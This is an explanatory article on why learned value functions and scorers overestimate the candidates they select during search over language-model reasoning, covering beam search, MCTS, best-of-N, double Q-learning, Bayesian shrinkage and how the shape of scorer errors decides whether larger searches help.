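# Overestimation of learned value functions during search, and its effect on language-model reasoning

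## What is a learned value function, and how does search use one?

A value function gives the expected final reward from a given situation, such as the expected result of a game from a chess position, or the chance that a half-written solution to a mathematics problem will be correct when finished. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large task, so researchers train a neural network, called a learned value function, to predict it. A search program generates several candidate moves or steps, uses the network to predict the value of each, and continues from those with the highest predictions. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero made the method well known, and since about 2023 researchers have applied it to language models that solve problems step by step.

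The predictions contain errors, and a program that keeps the highest of many predictions tends to keep one that is above the true value, which is called overestimation. The chosen candidate can still be the best available even if its score is too high. Showing that a larger search led to a worse choice therefore requires separate evidence that a smaller search would have picked a better candidate.

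### Reasoning as a tree

A language model might be asked how many bags a bakery fills if it bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 45 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 9. The model might write three steps: 6 × 12 = 72 rolls, 72 − 45 = 27 rolls left, and 27 ÷ 9 = 3 bags.

*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a solution in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The state is the partial solution, which consists of the question and the steps the model has written so far. Each new step is added to the end of this text to form the next state. The policy is the rule that produces the next step, in this case the language model. The reward is 0 until the final answer, which earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Most other work uses 1 and 0, which makes the expected reward equal to the probability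 of a correct answer.

Language models sample their text, so from any state the policy could have written something else. The possible solutions therefore form a tree, with the question at the root and finished answers at the tips. Suppose that after "72 rolls" the policy writes one of three next steps:

| Next step | How often the policy writes it | Chance that the policy then finishes correctly |
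|---|---|---|
| 72 − 45 = 27 rolls left | 70% | 90% |
| 72 ÷ 9 = 8 bags for all the rolls | 20% | 30% |
| 72 + 45 = 117 rolls | 10% | 10% |

The right-hand column shows the Q-function, which is the value of taking a given next step in a given state. The value of the state "72 rolls" is the average of that column, weighted by how often the policy takes each step: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70. Adding a step to the text involves no chance, and intermediate steps earn no reward. The Q-value of a step therefore equals the value of the state it leads to, so a model that rates states can also rate steps.

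A real tree has far more than three branches at each point, because a step can be any sentence. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) compare using whole sentences as steps with using single tokens (words or word fragments). With sentences, the tree is shallow, but the program can only sample a few of the possible branches; on grade-school word problems they allowed 6 branches and 8 levels. With tokens, the branches are easier to list, but the tree is much deeper. Newer reasoning models write very long texts with no clear division into steps. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut these texts into blocks and found that 4,096 tokens per block worked best.

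### Two quantities called "value"

The 70% above is specific to one policy. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) derives this probability interpretation from the standard definition of value as expected cumulative reward. If rewards are not discounted and the only reward is a final 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, the expected total is the probability of a correct answer.

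*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines value differently, as a state's own reward plus the highest value among its possible next states, $v(s) = r(s) + \max_a v(s \oplus a)$, where $s \oplus a$ is the state with step $a$ joined on. Unrolled to the end of the tree, this value is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, regardless of how likely the policy is to write a successful one.

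The two quantities differ widely in the second row of the table. Dividing first can still lead to the right answer, because all the rolls would fill 8 bags, the 45 sold rolls would have filled 5, and 8 − 5 = 3. But this policy usually leaves out the sale and answers 8, so it finishes correctly only 30% of the time. The value in Cinquin and colleagues' sense is 1 because a correct continuation exists. A model that predicts 0.6 for this state overestimates the policy's chance of success by 0.3 and underestimates Cinquin and colleagues' value by 0.4.

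A state's value also depends on what earns the reward. After the mistaken addition, "117 rolls", the policy sometimes corrects the error and reaches the right answer. If the reward depended only on the final answer, those continuations would count as successes. Cinquin and colleagues also require valid intermediate steps, so the value of that state is 0.

Training labels can follow either definition. In *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a language model completes a partial solution several times, eight in the main experiments, and a program checks the answers. The "soft" label is the share of completions that are correct. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one is correct. If the model succeeds from a given state 30% of the time, the soft label averages 0.30, but the hard label is 1 with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%.

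The chance of solving a problem from a partial solution depends on which policy continues it. The value model of Wang, Zhou and colleagues learns from completions by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but their experiments also use it to guide models with 7 and 14 billion. A perfect prediction for the small model would presumably be too low for a larger one that succeeds more often. "Value" is best reserved for the chance that the policy in use will succeed if it continues from a partial solution.

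### Where the scores come from

A scorer is any model or signal that rates candidates during search. A value model is a scorer that learns to predict the chance of a correct final answer. In Yu, Gao and Wang's method, the language model writes many complete solutions to each training question, a program marks each one right or wrong by its final answer, and every step in the solution receives that same mark. Predicting the mean of the marks minimizes the average squared error, so the value model's output for a partial solution approximates its chance of success. This doesn't guarantee a good approximation on unfamiliar text.

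A process reward model, or PRM, scores individual steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Such a model scores what the policy has already written, whereas a value model estimates how likely the policy is to reach a correct answer from there. In the bakery problem, "8 bags for all the rolls" is a correct step, but the policy is unlikely to reach the right answer from it. "117 rolls" is an error, and under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), every extension of an erroneous partial solution is also erroneous.

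The name "PRM" does not reliably indicate whether a scorer measures the correctness of a step or the probability of reaching a correct final answer from it; the training labels are a better guide. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) stresses this distinction and points out that training a PRM on the outcomes of completions implicitly uses the value model's principle. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer from there. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps to step correctness but acknowledges in a footnote that others use the term for something like a value function.

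The easiest scorer to obtain is the language model's own perplexity, which needs no extra training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses the negative logarithm of perplexity over the whole text so far, so a higher score means the model is more confident in the text. Confidence is only loosely related to correctness, so a fluent mistake can score well.

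When a scorer rates every step, the step scores must be combined into a single number before whole solutions can be compared. Suppose a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives about 0.51. Math-Shepherd takes the minimum, 0.6. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) use the last score, 0.95, which they found worked best for their process reward model.

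### Three search procedures

Best-of-N is the simplest procedure. The policy writes N complete solutions independently, without any influence from the scorer. The scorer then rates each solution, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

Step-level beam search brings the scorer in after every step. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe it with two numbers, K candidates and b survivors:

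1. The policy writes K versions of the first step.
2. The scorer rates all K partial solutions.
3. The program keeps the b highest-rated and discards the rest.
4. The policy writes K/b new next steps from each survivor, which makes K candidates again, and the procedure returns to the rating stage until the surviving solutions are complete.

With K = 4 and b = 2, beam search takes three rounds on the bakery problem, and the scorer rates 12 partial or complete solutions. Best-of-4 would also have the policy write 12 steps, but the scorer would rate only the 4 finished solutions. Beam search uses the scores three times to choose which solutions to keep, and it never returns to a partial solution it has dropped.

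Papers differ in how many candidates they generate and keep at each step. Dalal and colleagues let each of k survivors produce k continuations, so a beam width of 4 means 16 candidates per step. Papers also differ in how they choose the final answer from the surviving solutions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues got much better results from a vote weighted by the value model's scores than from taking the top-scored solution. This group rates candidates only once per block, so scoring takes well under 1% of the computation spent on generation.

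Snell and colleagues use a variant of beam search called lookahead search. The policy extends each candidate by up to k further steps, and the program uses the score at the end of that extension to decide whether to keep the original candidate. By their count, this takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary beam search.

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, keeps the tree in memory and revisits it. Chen and colleagues run many simulations, each with four operations. In selection, the program walks down from the question, at each state taking the step with the largest

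$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the running estimate of the step's value, $\pi$ depends on the probability the policy assigns to the step, $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier visits to the step, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as the step is visited more, so some simulations explore less-visited branches. In expansion, the policy generates new steps from the state where the walk ended. In evaluation, the value model rates the state at the end of the path. In backup, the program includes that rating in the running average of every step on the path back to the question.

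The scorer therefore supplies one rating per simulation. After the last simulation, the program builds a solution by starting at the top of the tree and repeatedly taking the step with the highest stored average. A step that has led to ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has an average of 0.8, whereas beam search would have relied on a single prediction. During training, the program has the correct answer and can use the true reward whenever a path reaches the end. It doesn't have the answer to a new question at inference, so Chen and colleagues have the value model rate finished solutions as well. They found MCTS too slow for everyday use and proposed step-level beam search, which needs less compute and omits the backup.

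Procedures called "MCTS" rely on the scorer in quite different ways. In the version that Cinquin and colleagues tested, the policy writes each path through to an answer, and the scorer rates only the finished solution. In the AlphaZero-style version of Feng and colleagues, the value model rates unfinished states, and the program takes one step after each batch of simulations and cannot undo it.

### Coverage and final accuracy

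Repeated sampling draws complete solutions independently, with no scorer during generation. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures its results in two ways. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Final accuracy is the share for which the single answer the system returns is correct, and it cannot exceed coverage.

Coverage grows as a model makes more attempts. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. But most of the 20 solutions will be wrong, and the user still has to find a correct one. Researchers can measure coverage on a benchmark by checking solutions against known answers. For a new question, coverage helps only if there is some other way to recognize a correct solution.

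Some tasks have such a check. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and unit tests can check code by running it. Brown and colleagues raised the share of real software issues that one model solved from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250 attempts, using the projects' own tests to check the solutions. The tests were not fully reliable, since they gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the problems.

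Mathematics word problems have no such check, and there coverage can rise much more than the accuracy of the selected answers. With a small Llama 3 model on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With only eight samples per problem, Cinquin and colleagues report average coverage of 79.8% across 23 sets of mathematics problems, and 72.7% accuracy for the best selection rule. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) examines problems that the model missed when it always wrote its most probable next token. Pools of 16 samples contained the correct answer for 79.03% of these problems, but the selection methods chose it for only some of them.

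Repeated sampling keeps everything the policy writes, so its coverage does not depend on any scorer. In guided search, a scorer decides which partial solutions continue. Yu, Li and Wang compute the coverage of guided search over the b solutions that survive to the end, so it depends on the scorer's earlier choices. If the program drops every partial solution that would have led to the correct answer of 3 bags, even a person with the answer key will find no correct solution to pick.

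## Why does the highest estimate tend to be too high?

Suppose a scorer rates $n$ partial solutions. Candidate $i$ has the true value $v_i$ and the predicted value $\hat{v}_i$. Suppose also that the predictions are unbiased, which means that each would average out to the true value if its error could be drawn again many times. The highest prediction still has an upward bias. To see why, let $b$ be the candidate with the highest true value. The highest prediction is at least as large as the prediction for $b$, because $b$ is one of the candidates, and the prediction for $b$ is correct on average:

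$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{v}_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat{v}_b] \;=\; v_b \;=\; \max_i v_i.$$

The two sides are equal only if $b$ always gets the highest prediction, and the left side is larger if errors sometimes give another candidate a higher one. The candidate the program picks is no better than $b$, so its prediction is too high on average by at least the difference between the two sides.

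This is the maximization bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler called it the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article on decision analysis. In their setting, a decision maker estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. The decision maker should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate on average, even if nobody has slanted the estimates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the short proof above and reproduces the article's main examples.

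### The size of the bias

In the simplest example, every option has a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The middle column below shows the expected value of the highest estimate.

| Number of candidates $n$ | Expected highest estimate | $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
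| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

These figures are in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the errors. If a value model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and every candidate's true chance of ending in a correct answer is 50%, the top score will be about 0.65 among 10 candidates and 0.82 among 1,000. These scores are approximate because a normal error can push a score above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Choosing the top-scoring candidate does no harm here, since all the candidates are equally good.

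The right-hand column is an upper bound, which Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, states as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, with the natural logarithm. The derivation is short. If $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the errors and $s$ is any positive number, then

$$e^{s\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s \max X_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{sX_i}\big] \;=\; n\,e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

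The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max X_i] \le (\log n)/s + s\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2\log n}/\sigma$. The bound holds even if the errors are not independent.

For independent errors, the expression also gives the growth rate, because the ratio between the two columns approaches 1 as $n$ increases. The ratio converges very slowly, and Hu and Tang (2026) caution in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the approximation holds only for large numbers of candidates. The growth is also slow. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73.

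Correlated errors usually make the bias smaller. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias disappears. Partial solutions to the same problem share the question and often several steps, so a scoring error that comes from the question will shift all their scores in the same direction. This shared error doesn't change which partial solution scores highest, so only the errors that differ between partial solutions contribute to the maximization bias.

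The overestimate is also smaller when the options differ in true value. With three equally valuable options and the same standard normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This falls to 0.54 when the options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and to 0.21 when they are worth −2, 0 and 2. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced much lower ones after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, for example. In the same table, the probability of picking the best option is 73% with values of −1, 0 and 1 and 92% with values of −2, 0 and 2, compared with a third for a random pick. Choosing by score can therefore be clearly worthwhile even when the selected score is well above the true value.

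### Overestimates in the training targets of Q-learning

So far the predictions have been fixed and unbiased. In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, the maximization bias also enters the data from which the program learns. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After it takes the action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it moves that estimate toward the target

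$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The target contains the highest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high. $Q(s,a)$ then becomes too high too, and later becomes part of the target for the states that lead to $s$. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the effect for one kind of error. Suppose the $n$ actions in state $s'$ are equally good and each estimate has an independent error, uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. On average, the highest of $n$ uniform draws lies a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the way up the interval. The highest error is therefore $2\varepsilon\frac{n}{n+1} - \varepsilon = \varepsilon\frac{n-1}{n+1}$ on average,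 and after discounting the target is too high by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With 5 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bias is $0.067\gamma$ if all actions have the same value, and between zero and that amount if their values differ. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near the maximum in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, and closer to zero in board games, where few moves are good.

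A bias as small as 0.067 can add up along a path. In a task with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a discount factor of 0.95, the true values along the best path are 1, 0.95 and 0.90, going backward from the last action before the goal. If every update adds the full 0.067 before discounting, the learned values are 1, 1.01 and 1.03. These increase with distance from the goal, so a program that follows the highest value will not move toward the goal. Thrun and Schwartz show that this reversal occurs when $\gamma > 1/(1+c)$, where $c = \varepsilon\frac{n-1}{n+1}$. In this example, the threshold is about 0.94.

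This calculation assumes the maximum overestimation at every step. A second calculation assumes that the program has already learned all the later values on the path correctly, and finds how large $\varepsilon$ can be before a single biased update is enough to rank the actions in the wrong order. For a path of 60 steps with 5 actions at each step, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward. Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. With their most successful learning method, training failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With one of the less successful neural networks, the learned values often exceeded the correct targets by 10 or more, although no state could be worth more than 1.

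### Separate estimates for choosing and evaluating

The target in Q-learning uses the same estimates twice, first to choose the best next action and then to say how good it is. An error that makes an action look good enough to be chosen also inflates its value. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separates the two uses. The program learns two Q-functions, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, from different experiences. When it updates $Q^A$, it picks the next action with $Q^A$ but takes that action's value from $Q^B$:

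$$r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s', a')\big).$$

Double Q-learning randomly chooses between two updates: $Q^A$ picks the action and $Q^B$ estimates its value, or the reverse. If the two sets of errors are independent and average zero, $Q^B$'s estimate is correct on average for whichever action $Q^A$ picked. That action will sometimes not be the best one, so the result can be lower on average than the highest true value. Double Q-learning therefore replaces a bias that is zero or positive with one that is zero or negative. Under these assumptions, the bias is zero when all the actions are equally good.

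Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets that each lose about 5 cents on average, and one action that ends the game and pays nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning with a common learning-rate schedule valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A better schedule reduced this to about $9.60. The bets rise in value together because each one returns the player to the same table, so the highest current estimate enters the next target of all 170. The estimate for leaving stays correctly at zero, so a program that followed these values would keep betting forever. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much more quickly.

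In a second experiment, on a small grid with random rewards, double Q-learning found much better routes than Q-learning, even though after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was hardly any closer to the true value than Q-learning's.

The lookup tables in these experiments are too small for most tasks. DQN, short for deep Q-network, replaces the table with a neural network, and its developers had trained it to play Atari video games from the screen image. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, asked whether it overestimates too. They first proved a lower bound that does not depend on how the errors arise. Suppose $m$ actions have the same true value, the errors in their estimates sum to zero, and the mean squared error is $C > 0$. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

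$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

This bound holds for any set of errors that meets the conditions, whether or not they are independent. With 10 actions and a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.1, the highest estimate is too high by at least 0.033. This minimum occurs when nine estimates are slightly too high and one is far too low. If the errors were independent and normal with the same typical size, the highest estimate would be too high by about 0.15 on average. The bound shrinks as the number of actions grows, even though the typical overestimation increases.

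The highest estimate can be too high even without random noise. The same group fitted a curve for each of 10 equally good actions, using exact values at a few sampled points. Between those points, the curves had different errors, and the highest estimate was above the true value almost everywhere.

The Atari test compared the network's average prediction with the discounted reward its best policy collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates became extreme, and the scores fell as the estimates rose.

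Double DQN makes the smallest change to DQN that separates choosing an action from evaluating it. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, called the target network, to stabilize training. Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, this raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%. In a harder test that began from positions in a human expert's games, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. All the other settings had been tuned for DQN, so the improvement is good evidence that the overestimates had been leading to worse policies.

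Overestimation did not hurt performance in every game. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating the values of its actions, and switching to double DQN lowered the Centipede score from 63% to 21%. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the actions keep the same ranking, so the policy does not change. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the damage to errors that differ between states and actions, which bootstrapping then spreads.

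The older copy is a weak substitute for an independent estimate because it shares most of its errors with the current network. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two Q-functions on different batches of experience, using each to supply values for the other's targets. Although the two shared most of their network, this method reduced overestimation more than double DQN did and outperformed it in 47 of 57 Atari games.

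### Bias from training and bias from search

Most of the value models for mathematics described earlier lack the feedback loop of Q-learning because they do not learn from their own predictions. Yu, Gao and Wang's model and Math-Shepherd, for example, learn from the final answers of complete solutions.

The maximization bias still appears when a program searches with such a model, because the argument at the beginning of this section requires only that errors average zero, however the model was trained. Suppose a value model overestimates half the partial solutions and underestimates the other half by the same amount. A test on randomly chosen partial solutions will find no average error. But search favors those with the highest scores, where overestimates are more common, so the average error among them is positive.

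Hu and Tang measured this without a learned scorer. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for several tasks. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. The score was the share of questions answered correctly, which is an unbiased estimate of accuracy for any instructions fixed in advance. After repeated rounds on the same 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on 600 others. With 256 questions, which made the scores less noisy, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

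The idea behind double Q-learning applies here. Rescoring the chosen candidate with a second scorer whose errors are independent of the first's and average zero gives a value that is correct on average, but it doesn't change which candidate was chosen.

Two scorers can easily share errors even if they learn from separate data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies programs that use predicted outcomes to assign people to treatments or places. It shows that choosing assignments with one half of the data and evaluating them with the other removes the bias only if the predictions are unbiased. Models that are too simple, or that were deliberately smoothed in training to prevent overfitting, can make the same systematic mistakes on both halves. In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, designed so that no assignment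 could do better than a random one, the usual evaluation method still reported employment gains of around 60%.

### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what was known beforehand. Suppose the true values of candidates in general follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, which is the prior. A candidate's estimate adds an error with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value given the estimate is

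$$m + h\,(\hat{v} - m), \qquad h = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The factor $h$ is between 0 and 1, so the formula moves the estimate toward the prior mean, and moves it further when the error variance is larger. If the prior and the error variances are right, the adjusted value is the average true value of candidates with that estimate. The candidate with the highest adjusted value will then, on average, have a true value equal to its adjusted value.

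Suppose three partial solutions have scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the prior mean is 0.50, and the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $h$ is one half, and the adjusted scores are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. The first candidate's score falls by 0.15, but it still ranks first. The adjustment preserves the order of any set of candidates with the same prior and the same positive $h$. It can still affect a decision that compares a score with something outside the set, such as a threshold for stopping the search.

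The order can change if the errors differ in size. Suppose the first score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second has one of 0.05:

| Candidate | Score | Standard deviation of error | $h$ | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.66 |

The second candidate is now the better choice. Its score is lower, but much less of it is likely to be luck. A lower-scoring candidate can also be the better choice if the candidates have different prior means, for example because one type of step has usually worked better in the past.

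This correction requires a prior and an estimate of each candidate's error. Hu and Tang could calculate the error directly because they had every candidate's answer to every question. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate of its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. Shrinking the measured advantages by an estimated factor brought their average to within 0.6 points of the real average, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses unequal errors by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor in addition to one shared by all.

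Ben-Haim questions where the prior would come from and proposes a rule that doesn't need one. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that would still meet it after the largest error in its estimate, measured in standard deviations. With a minimum of 0.60, the first candidate in the table has a margin of one standard deviation and the second has a margin of two, so the second is chosen again. With a minimum of 0.75, only the first candidate's estimate is high enough. The rule requires choosing a minimum instead of a prior.

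Training a value model to minimize squared error already shrinks its estimates somewhat toward the average. When the model cannot distinguish good partial solutions from bad ones, the prediction that minimizes its error is their average value. It may therefore be well calibrated on text like its training data, so that about 70% of the partial solutions it scores at 0.7 lead to correct answers. But Bastani and colleagues show that a model can be accurate and calibrated on past data and still overestimate the cases an optimizer picks, because the optimizer picks cases that were rare in that data.

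## When does an overestimate lead to a worse choice?

The simplest case is best-of-N, in which the program chooses once from N complete solutions. Writing more solutions can raise the top score but never lower it, and usually increases the overestimate. The returned solution gets worse only if solutions with very high scores are, on average, worse than solutions with moderately high ones.

### The top of the ranking

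Imagine that the scorer ranks a huge number of the policy's solutions to one problem. Let $u$ be a solution's position in this ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of the solutions at position $u$. If solutions are simply right or wrong, $Q(u)$ is the share that are right. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a standard identity for the expected quality of the chosen solution:

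$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the chosen solution's position in the ranking. A random solution is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so all N solutions are below position $u$ with probability $u^N$, whose derivative is $Nu^{N-1}$. With one solution, every position has equal weight, and $V_1$ is the average quality of a random solution. As N grows, the weight shifts toward the top. For large N, the chosen solution comes from the top $1/N$ of the ranking about 63% of the time and from the top $3/N$ about 95% of the time.

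Suppose 20% of the solutions in the lower half of the ranking are correct, 60% of those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, and 10% of those in the top 1%.

| N | Chance that the chosen solution is from the top 1% | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 6 | 6% | 56% |
| 64 | 47% | 36% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

This scorer is useful for small N but worse than a random pick for large N. A test on randomly chosen solutions would probably miss the fault, because it affects only one solution in a hundred.

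Only the ranking appears in the identity, so an adjustment that raises every score but keeps the order has no effect on the result.

Gui and colleagues also derive the benefit of one more solution:

$$V_{N+1} - V_N = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

An extra solution changes the result only if it outranks the best of the first N. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the first N are all below position $u$ and the new one is above it. If $Q$ never falls as $u$ increases, the integral cannot be negative, so a larger N never lowers $V_N$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V_N$ also has at most one peak, and the best N is then the first one at which another solution would not raise $V_N$.

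A fault at the top of the ranking has little effect until the number of solutions, $N$, is large. If two scorers have the same $Q$ except in the top fraction $\delta$, their chances of choosing a correct solution differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$. For a fault in the top 0.1%, this limit is 1 percentage point with 10 solutions and 63 points with 1,000. Tests with up to 100 solutions therefore cannot show that 10,000 would be safe. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite test can do this without further assumptions about the scorer.

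### How the distribution of errors affects the choice

Whether $Q$ falls near the top depends on the scorer's errors. Suppose that a solution's quality is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and that its score is this quality plus an independent random error. A wrong solution needs an error of $s$ to reach the score $s$, whereas a correct one needs only $s-1$. If $f$ is the probability density of the errors, Bayes' rule gives

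$$\text{odds of correct, given } s \;=\; \text{odds of correct beforehand} \times \frac{f(s-1)}{f(s)}.$$

The odds after a very high score depend on how much rarer the larger error is. Suppose that 30% of solutions are correct.

Normal errors become rarer at an increasing rate as they get larger. If their standard deviation is 1, the ratio is $e^{s - 1/2}$, so a solution that scores 2 is correct 66% of the time and one that scores 4 is correct 93% of the time. A higher score is always better evidence that a solution is correct, and a larger N always helps.

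Laplace errors have a density proportional to $e^{-|t|/b}$, which falls by the same factor with each additional unit of error. The ratio is therefore $e^{1/b}$ for every score above 1. With $b = 1$, solutions that score above 1 are correct 54% of the time, whether the score is 2 or 20. Best-of-N accuracy therefore rises with $N$ and levels off at 54%.

When errors are heavy-tailed, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. If the density of large errors falls as $t^{-4}$, the ratio is $(s/(s-1))^4$. A solution with a score of 10 is then correct 40% of the time, and one with a score of 100 is correct 31% of the time, about the same as a random pick. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a very high score is little evidence that a solution is correct. Best-of-N may help at first, but as N grows, its accuracy eventually returns to that of a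 random pick.

Gui and colleagues prove corresponding results for any bounded measure of quality, and add the case in which the typical size of the error depends on quality:

| Errors | Best-of-N as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Approaches the highest possible quality |
| Laplace, independent of quality | Rises to a plateau below the highest quality |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to the average quality of a random pick |
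| Normal, with a standard deviation that depends on quality | Approaches the quality level with the largest errors |

When errors are normally distributed and constant in size, the overestimate can grow while the choice improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton analyze the case in which quality is also normally distributed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The expected quality of a solution, given its score, is then the same weighted average as in Smith and Winkler's correction. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, on average half of the score's distance above its mean is real quality and half is error. Using the expected maxima from the previous section, the best of 10 solutions has an average score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The average overestimate also rises from 1.09 to 1.77, the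 same increase as in quality.

The improvement is slow, however. When each solution is either right or wrong and errors are normally distributed, the chance of choosing a wrong solution falls more slowly than any negative power of N.

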